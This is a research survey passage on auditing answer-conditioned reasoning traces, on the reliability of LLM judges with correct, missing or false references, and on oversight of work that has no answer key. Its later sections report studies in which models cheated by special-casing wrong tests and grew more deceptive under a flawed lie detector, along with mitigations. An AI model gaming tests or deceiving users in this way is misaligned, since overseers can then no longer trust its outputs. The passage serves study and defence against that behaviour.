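Auditors might trust conditioned traces for questions the writer could already answer, and inspect only those for questions it failed unaided. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a study from the ICML 2026 conference, tested whether that trust is justified. It used HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Each model first answered the questions unaided. It then received the correct answers and explained them, and the researchers compared its steps with reference reasoning.

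The explanations often failed to match the reference, even for questions that the model had answered correctly by itself. An explanation can differ from the reference and still be valid, but the errors included missing key facts, flawed reasoning and irrelevant additions. Giving the model the supporting evidence along with the answer helped substantially on HotpotQA, but less consistently on MuSiQue. If the student model will also receive the evidence when deployed, as in a system that searches documents, adding it is an easy improvement. Otherwise, the model writing the explanations will have both the answer and evidence that the student lacks.

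Using a model to check the reasoning can be unreliable. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested reasoning models on mathematics solutions with valid answers and trivial flaws in the steps. Some frontier models scored as low as 48% at grading these solutions, although they could solve nearly all the problems. People were only 6% worse at grading than at solving. The models often worked out the answer, found that it matched, and then justified steps they had identified as odd. Before relying on a model judge, an auditor can plant errors in some sound traces and count how many the judge catches.

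Judging each step separately also misses some failures. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) examined 2,598 responses to multi-step questions and found 145 that failed as a whole even though the evidence and earlier steps supported every step. These were 7.0% of the responses with sound steps. In nearly half of them, the final answer didn't match the reasoning. A correctness filter catches this mismatch when the answer is wrong, but not when the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong, as Phan and colleagues saw in their hinted writer.

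HEAL includes a small audit of this kind. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether each trace in samples of 30 derived its answer.

| Source of traces | Invalid or shortcut reasoning |
|---|---|
| Blind | 1 of 30 |
| Answer shown from the start, before filtering | 5 of 30 |
| Answer shown from the start, after filtering | 2 of 30 |
| Repaired partway through, before filtering | 8 of 30 |
| Repaired partway through, after filtering | 3 of 30 |
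| Removed by the filter | 17 of 30 |

With samples this small, the improvement within either kind of trace could be due to chance. But 17 of the 30 removed traces were unacceptable, compared with 5 of the 60 retained conditioned ones, and that difference is much too large to be due to chance. The filter is also wasteful, since the other 13 traces it removed were acceptable.

### Training two small students

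The comparisons so far can only predict harm. An auditor can measure it by training one student on the blind traces alone and another on the same traces plus the conditioned ones. Both should start from the same model and receive the same number of updates. Lee and colleagues' main comparison used only 935 traces and about 20 updates per student, so a test like this can use a small fraction of the full run's compute.

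Small tests detect only large effects. If two students disagree on $d$ of $n$ test problems, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about $\sqrt d/n$. With 50 disagreements on 500 problems, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a two-point difference could easily be chance. A short training run may also fail to predict the result of a long one. A large drop in accuracy is a good reason to stop, but a small difference in either direction isn't enough to decide.

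### Repairs that keep the answer out of the training text

The simplest repair is to sample more traces without showing the model the answer. But some of the new traces will reach the correct answer by a lucky guess or by recall. In Mang and colleagues' test of answering without reasoning, the top 64 answers included the correct one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark.

The larger drawback is the low yield. In HEAL's experiments, raising blind attempts per problem from 30 to 128 improved a 14-billion-parameter student's average only from 49.3% to 50.8%. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a large mathematics dataset within 32 attempts.

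For problems the student still can't solve, a pipeline can turn the reference into a partial hint and have the student work out the rest during reinforcement learning. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, have the model explain the gold answer and then reduce the explanation to the general knowledge the problem requires. For Julia's problem, the hint might be "undo the changes in reverse order". Their method, NuRL, adds the hint to the prompt only when every attempt fails.

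The NuRL experiments compared four kinds of hint. General cues worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution's steps, then a full explanation, and finally the gold answer. Models given the answer learned to repeat it without reasoning, even though the prompt warned against accepting it blindly. With cues that the models wrote themselves, NuRL beat plain GRPO by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. Restricting hints to problems the model had failed had a larger effect. One model scored 58.0% on MATH-500 with this restriction, 53.1% with hints on every problem, and 56.9% without hints.

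Chen and colleagues also report that the hints raise the limit of what a model can solve, because the model solved more GPQA questions within 1,024 attempts. This is weak evidence because GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would almost always succeed in that many attempts.

POPE gives the student the opening of a human-written solution. Qu and colleagues used it on problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts, and looked for the shortest opening that led to at least one success. They trained on equal numbers of prompts with and without the opening, but never trained the student to imitate the opening itself. The student solved 10% more of the hard training problems. On competition benchmarks, its single-attempt accuracy reached up to 58%, compared with 48% for the original model.

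In one variation, the prompt told the model to use the opening without restating any of it. The model then did better with the opening and worse without it. Qu and colleagues think that revisiting the early steps helps the model learn to reach them unaided, so telling it to conceal the help is counterproductive here too.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the hint writer along with the student. It scores each hint by whether it leads to successful attempts and by how well that success is likely to transfer to the prompt without the hint. All these methods also need the control recommended earlier, which uses a meaningless hint or no hint. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) used short critiques of a student's mistakes in self-distillation on financial problems, and found that the information in them was mostly unnecessary.

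### Repairs that keep the conditioned traces

HEAL's filter scores each step of a conditioned trace by dividing how surprising the step is by how uncertain the answer remains afterwards:

$$R_t=\frac{\text{perplexity of step }t}{-\log P(a\mid q,\ \text{steps up to }t)+0.01}$$

A routine step with a perplexity of 2 that leaves the answer's probability at 1% scores about 0.4. A leap with a perplexity of 8 that raises it to 95% scores about 130. The filter ignores the last two steps and ranks each trace by its highest score among the rest. However, once a trace has properly derived its answer, a routine checking step with a perplexity of 2 can score about 100, so the filter may penalize careful checking.

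HEAL's choice of where to cut failed attempts helps less than the repair as a whole. Cutting at random points lowered the student's average from 58.9% to 56.1%, while leaving out the repaired attempts lowered it to 54.4%. HEAL's advantage over blind sampling with the same budget was 7.8 points for one student but only 2.8 for another that started 20 points higher.

OpenMathInstruct-1, a mathematics dataset from 2024, shows the writer a reference solution with the intermediate numbers masked. For Julia's problem, the writer might see "x + A − B = C, so x = D". It has to do the arithmetic but is still shown the method, and choosing the method may be the hard part. NuRL's partial solutions, a related case, worked better than full explanations but worse than general cues.

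In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) address a different problem with explanations, which is that some don't support their answers. They read 100 explanations that GPT-3 had written for known answers and found that 42% added no new information and 37% didn't justify the answer. When generating explanations, their teacher model therefore favours words that are more likely when the prompt contains the correct answer than when it contains a wrong one. This raised the share of explanations that support the answer from 48% to 63% on a set of yes-or-no questions.

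The student also trains on explanations for wrong answers, labeled as counterfactual, and learns to give whichever answer the explanation supports. On the same questions, reading the student's explanations raised a separate model's accuracy at predicting the student's answers by 29.4 points, compared with 19.4 points for a student trained the ordinary way. The student's own accuracy stayed at about 61%. SCOTT makes the answer follow from the explanation, but it deliberately makes the teacher's text depend more on the gold answer, so it doesn't help the student find an answer that isn't already known.

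*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trains a model to write reasoning traces backward from answers. This generator learns to reconstruct real Qwen traces from the conversation and the response, while a critic learns to tell real traces from generated ones. Wang then replaced Fable 5's reasoning in 5,000 coding examples with generated traces and kept its responses. A 9-billion-parameter student trained on the new version scored 68.3% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% on MBPP+, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% when trained on the original reasoning.

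Each result comes from one training run, and the student with the original reasoning swung between 66.5% and 33.5% on HumanEval+ at different checkpoints, although its disadvantage on MBPP+ appeared at every checkpoint. The paper also advertises a data service based on the method, so an independent replication would be valuable. More importantly for auditors, a judge rated the generated traces as likely to be genuine as real ones (0.68 and 0.66), and they scored 0.82 when the critic picked the best of four. A conditioned trace can therefore pass for a blind one, though these scores measure style, not correctness.

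| Repair | Problems it can recover | Main extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blind sampling | Those the writer solves occasionally | Many failed attempts | Direct, with small gains from more attempts |
| Partial hints (NuRL, POPE) | Those the student solves only with a hint | Online reinforcement learning | Direct, with gains over training without hints |
| Filtered repairs (HEAL) | Some that fail in nearly all of 30 attempts | Up to 200 repairs per problem, plus scoring | Direct for three students |
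| Masked solutions | Those with a written solution the writer can follow | Written solutions and masking | Indirect |
| Skeletons | Any with a good reference response | Two-stage writing, and a trained writer for the best results | Direct for chat, but large losses on AIME |
| Counterfactual training (SCOTT) | Any with a gold answer and a plausible wrong one | A second set of explanations | Direct for consistency, no gain in accuracy |
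| Trained backward writer (TraceForge) | Any with a good reference response | Training a generator and a critic | One run per dataset |

For preference data, the tied pairs described earlier are a further option.

### A worked audit

A hypothetical dataset is built from 10,000 mathematics problems. The writer made four blind attempts at each problem, then retried the failures with the answer in the prompt. The dataset labels 7,600 traces as blind and 2,100 as conditioned, and the other 300 problems have no trace. The prompt logs show that 200 of the "blind" traces came from a retry job that included the answer, so the correct counts are 7,400 blind and 2,300 conditioned.

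The auditors choose 300 problems that the writer solved blind and have it solve them again with the conditioned prompt. Among the 280 problems where both traces are correct, the answer appears early in 126 conditioned traces (45%) and 70 blind ones (25%). Lee and colleagues found a similar 20-point rise for Qwen3-8B, and a 16-point loss when all its training traces were conditioned. Conditioned traces make up 24% of this dataset, so a loss of up to about 4 points seems plausible.

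Next, reviewers read 100 conditioned traces and 100 blind traces from the dataset and find unsupported or invalid reasoning in 31 of the conditioned traces and 6 of the blind ones. At that rate, about 700 of the 2,300 conditioned traces are flawed. The auditors also pick 200 of the 2,300 problems and allow the writer up to 32 more blind attempts at each problem. The writer solves 110 of them. Reviewers read 50 of the new traces and find flawed reasoning in 6. This 12% rate is higher than the 6% for the original blind traces, which came from easier problems, but much lower than the 31% for conditioned traces.

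Finally, the auditors train two small students and test them on 1,000 held-out problems. The student trained only on the 7,400 blind traces solves 712, and the student trained on all 9,700 traces solves 684. The first student solves 88 problems that the second misses, and the second solves 60 that the first misses, so the difference is 2.8 points with a standard error of about 1.2. A second pair, trained with a different random seed, differs by 2.1 points in the same direction.

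The auditors decide to remove all 2,300 conditioned traces and resample those problems without showing the model the reference answers. They expect to recover about 1,265 problems, using at most 73,600 attempts, and to set aside the remaining 1,035 or so for reinforcement learning with partial hints. Before the full run, they will train another small student to check that the new traces help.

Filtering the conditioned traces might also have worked, but someone would have had to check the reasoning in all 2,300 and discard nearly a third. The auditors prefer resampling because the student does better without the conditioned traces, and the writer can solve more than half of those problems without seeing the answer.

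## Overseeing work that has no reference answer

Developers train and test judge and critic models mostly on problems with known answers, because they need those answers to reward correct verdicts and to count wrong ones. They then want to use these models on work that nobody can easily check, such as a research plan or a long analysis. A judge's test score may be weak evidence of how well it will judge such work, especially if it could see the answers during the test.

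### Matching a key and finding an error

Without the reference answer, a judge has to find the error rather than just compare answers. A simple calculation shows how much having the reference answer can inflate a test score.

Suppose a judge can solve a share $s$ of the problems it grades. Without the key, its verdict is right with probability $a$ on those problems and $b$ on the rest, so its accuracy is

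$$A=s\,a+(1-s)\,b$$

When the judge has the key, its accuracy depends mainly on how well it compares answers, and $s$ hardly matters. The table below uses invented numbers. In this example, half the responses are correct, the judge compares answers with 97% accuracy, and $a$ is 90%. The judge accepts every response to a problem it can't solve, so $b$ is 50%.

| Problems the judge can solve | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without it | Correct share of the responses it accepts without the key |
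|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 86% | 83% |
| 60% | 97% | 74% | 67% |
| 20% | 97% | 58% | 54% |

On the hardest problems, the score with the reference answer is unchanged, but without it the accepted responses are hardly better than a random selection. DeepSeek-GRM-27B's results with and without the reference showed that large gaps also occur in practice.

Accepting everything is an extreme assumption, but real judges do err in that direction. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to credit wrong answers without a reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human annotations suggested that most of these changes were improvements.

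### Judges with correct, missing and wrong references

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) in effect measured $a$ and $b$ separately. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and human experts graded the responses. Five of the same models then served as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

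The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts about which of two responses was correct. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: expert's reference | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own answer as reference | Couldn't answer: expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
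| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it couldn't answer, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. An expert's reference closed most of the gap. Asking the judge to write its own reference raised agreement on questions it could answer (from 0.78 to 0.86 for GPT-4o) but usually lowered it on those it couldn't. An average over all questions can hide this drop.

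A judge may also form an unverified reference without writing it down. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave a judge short factual answers to check. It flagged 20% of the correct answers as wrong when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. They suspect the question led the judge to guess an answer and then mark down anything different, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

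Incorrect references have produced results that seem to conflict. Krumdick and colleagues edited some references to look right but lead to a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five judges was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with the expert's reference, and 0.21 with the edited one. A reference answer to an unrelated question did little harm (0.50). The judges mostly followed the false references but sometimes detected the error and rejected the reference.

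In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw the same tendency in judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a program, such as the ID of a rental car. They replaced the correct value in reference texts with a wrong one. On two benchmarks with errors made by real models, four judges then accepted 15 to 57 percentage points fewer correct values and 20 to 58 points more wrong ones.

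By contrast, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that model judges often ignored a false reference. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions and told the judges to grade by the new ones. On science questions with a random replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length fell to 85.2%, and the ordinary version to 49.3%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer.

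Prior knowledge probably explains the difference. Training may give a model a strong prior about a well-known scientific fact, but not about which car ID a search returned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also found that famous people caused more trouble as replacements than obscure people did. If this is right, judges rely on the reference most when they have no other way to check the work, which is also when a mistake in the reference is hardest to notice.

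### When the reference is one good answer among many

A reference can mislead a judge even when it is correct. Kumar and colleagues compared two tasks in which a judge looks for errors, one using sentences from news summaries and the other using short answers to factual questions. The scores average the share of errors the judge catches and the share of correct text it does not flag, so 0.5 is chance.

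| Additional material the judge saw | News summaries | Factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| A correct reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| The source text | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

There are many good ways to summarize an article, so a correct sentence may be missing from the reference summary. When the judge saw the reference summary alongside the article, it flagged 70% of the correct sentences, compared with 31% when it saw only the article, apparently because it treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. This result comes from one judge and one dataset, although two repeat runs gave consistent results.

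The reference helped the judge on factual questions, but partly because a correct answer repeats the reference, so the judge can approve it by matching words. Catching wrong answers is a fairer test, and the judge caught 88.2% of them with the reference and 85.0% with the source.

Poor verdicts do more damage when a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its responses to prompts with checkable requirements, using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the prompt. The share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it feedback raised the share to 87%, and giving it a list of the requirements it had missed raised the share to 90%. Hiding the whole prompt is unusually severe, but feedback from a judge that saw the request without the requirements did nearly as much harm. Tests of a critic for work that nobody can check therefore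 need a control in which the model revises without feedback.

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals have no answer key when someone has to choose between them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, and the benchmark includes only judgments they reported being highly confident in. On the resulting 92 pairs, estimated human agreement was 77%, while Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60%.

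With 92 pairs, the standard error of a 60% score is about 5 points, so the result is only just distinguishable from guessing but more clearly below the human figure. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web.

The labels are also preferences rather than outcomes, and experts can agree on a proposal that later fails. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, but its labels come from reviewers' soundness scores, which are opinions too.

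Benchmarks like these could test whether training on checkable problems transfers. A developer would score a judge on TASTE, train it on mathematics problems with known answers, and score it again. None of the experiments described here ran this test, and with 92 pairs, the test would detect only a large effect. If the judge's two versions disagreed on 30 pairs, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be about 6 points. The closest evidence is the poor RewardBench score of the judge that Mahan and colleagues trained on rationalized verdicts, which is discouraging but indirect.

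### Honest solutions from a prompt that encouraged cheating

Even if a developer had a perfect judge of outcomes, the training data could still teach an unwanted habit. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, showed this with simple programming problems. Each prompt included several tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong one, which the researchers counted as cheating.

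They built and used the dataset in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning and a program for each problem, under a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem and selected honest ones, using a model to detect cheating. They removed two or three further cheats by hand, which left 146 examples.
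3. They trained one copy of the model on these examples with the system prompt deleted, and another with the prompt left in place.
4. They tested both copies on new problems of the same kind, with and without the system prompt.

Both copies learned from the same honest programs, but the one trained without the prompt cheated more than the original model, and the one trained with it cheated less.

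The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. In one example, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noted the mistake, considered adding a special condition to pass the test, and then wrote a correct program. Such thoughts are a response to an instruction in the system prompt, so deleting that prompt teaches the student to consider cheating when nobody has suggested it.

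The researchers also trained other models on the same data. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before the training. But in every model, deleting the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. This makes it less likely that the effect depends entirely on statistical traces that only a copy of the model that wrote the data could pick up, though all the models came from OpenAI.

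One reader of the post asked whether the reasoning was so suspicious that the result was unsurprising. The researchers then found that half of the traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one of the tests as wrong. In a random sample of ten traces, two were clearly suspicious, one was borderline, and seven looked innocent. The reasoning therefore showed visible signs of the problem in some traces, but many had none.

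Another reader suspected that the filter had missed some cheating. Two facts address most of this objection. The dataset was small enough for the researchers to inspect much of it by hand, and they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked between an honest program and a cheating one, so no judge was needed.

However, "perfect" refers only to the absence of cheating, and the labels allowed honest mistakes. For example, one of the ten published samples is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it counts the zeros to the left of each 1 instead of those to the right. For the list [1, 0], it returns 0 when the answer is 1.

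The experiment also lacks an important control, a student trained on the programs without the reasoning. If cheating still rose in that student, the reasoning couldn't be the whole explanation. The researchers tested only one kind of task, and they don't think this mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat.

### Choosing prompts that reduce misbehaviour

The same mismatch between prompts can also help developers. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a response under a prompt that discourages a particular misbehaviour, then trains on that response under a prompt that permits the misbehaviour. For example, a model that writes under "be honest to the user" and trains under "lie to the user" learns to be honest even when prompted to lie.

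The method is meant for rewards with known flaws. In one experiment, the reward came from a system that caught 70% of lies and favoured those it missed. Ordinary training raised the deception rate by up to 49 points unless the researchers strongly limited how far the model could drift. When the model wrote under the honest prompt and was trained under a neutral one, the rate fell by 1.7 points.

In a programming task with one wrong test per problem, ordinary training raised the share of cheating solutions to as much as 33%. When the model instead wrote solutions under a prompt that discouraged cheating and was trained on them under a prompt that encouraged it, the share of cheating solutions was about 11%, and over 53% of solutions were correct.

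On chat tasks with easily exploited scoring rules, exploitation fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the writing prompt. Using the same prompt for both increased exploitation, whether that prompt encouraged it, discouraged it or didn't mention it. A general invitation to exploit the scoring rule also worked better than a description of the specific trick, so the developer may not have to predict every form of misbehaviour.

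Recontextualization has drawbacks. With a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization reduced it only to 6.0% and earned slightly less reward. The method sometimes made models worse at following instructions, as one would expect from training on responses that disobey the prompt. The researchers also warn that it may become less effective over longer training runs.

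### What carries over to oversight

These two studies directly support a limited conclusion. Removing bad outcomes doesn't remove the influence of the prompt that produced the remaining text.

A judge trained on justifications of known verdicts may acquire a similar fault, though this is an extrapolation. Both pipelines hide part of the writer's prompt, filter by outcome and train on the reasoning. But a student can absorb an instruction to cheat or to be honest as a general rule, whereas a gold answer is a different fact for each problem. For the same reason, recontextualization can't teach a student answers it can't work out.

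The reference experiments have limits too. Krumdick and colleagues show directly that judges are less reliable on questions they can't answer, but experts could answer all of those questions, and the researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Problems that nobody can answer may be harder to judge or differ in some other way. Newer judges can answer more of the questions, which should raise $s$ in the earlier formula but doesn't show how reliable they are on the questions they still can't answer.

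### The case for a better-informed overseer

Despite these problems, giving some overseers the reference answer can still be useful. In the middle row of the first table, the judge was right 97% of the time with the reference answer and 74% without it. If it labelled 10,000 responses for training, about 300 labels would be wrong with the answer and 2,600 without it. The developer can use the more accurate labels to reward a second judge that never sees the reference answer.

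The extra information can sometimes remain available after training. Ma and colleagues had a separate model read an agent's full history and record the value it expected and its source. Judges then received this reference with their usual shortened input. In a test where the judges' usual input showed a wrong value but not the correct one, they ranked correct values above wrong ones only 40% to 49% of the time without the reference, and more than 98% of the time with it. The method uses only records that the deployed system already has, so it needs no answer key.

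A model that writes such a reference should not see the response under review. When Ma and colleagues showed a model the proposed value, it gave a wrong expected value up to six times as often. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment that found a similar weakness in people. Those who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Experts who label responses should therefore record their own verdicts before they see the judge's.

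References also need checking. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers that came with their mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. A judge that follows such references passes their errors on to the models it trains. References can also come from a model. Agreement was 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct, compared with 0.69 with the experts' own answers.

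Before deploying the second judge, the developer should test it with the prompt it will receive in use, which has no reference, and report its accuracy separately for problems it can and can't solve. For tasks without an answer key, the test needs fresh expert labels, and a model can replace only some of them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.
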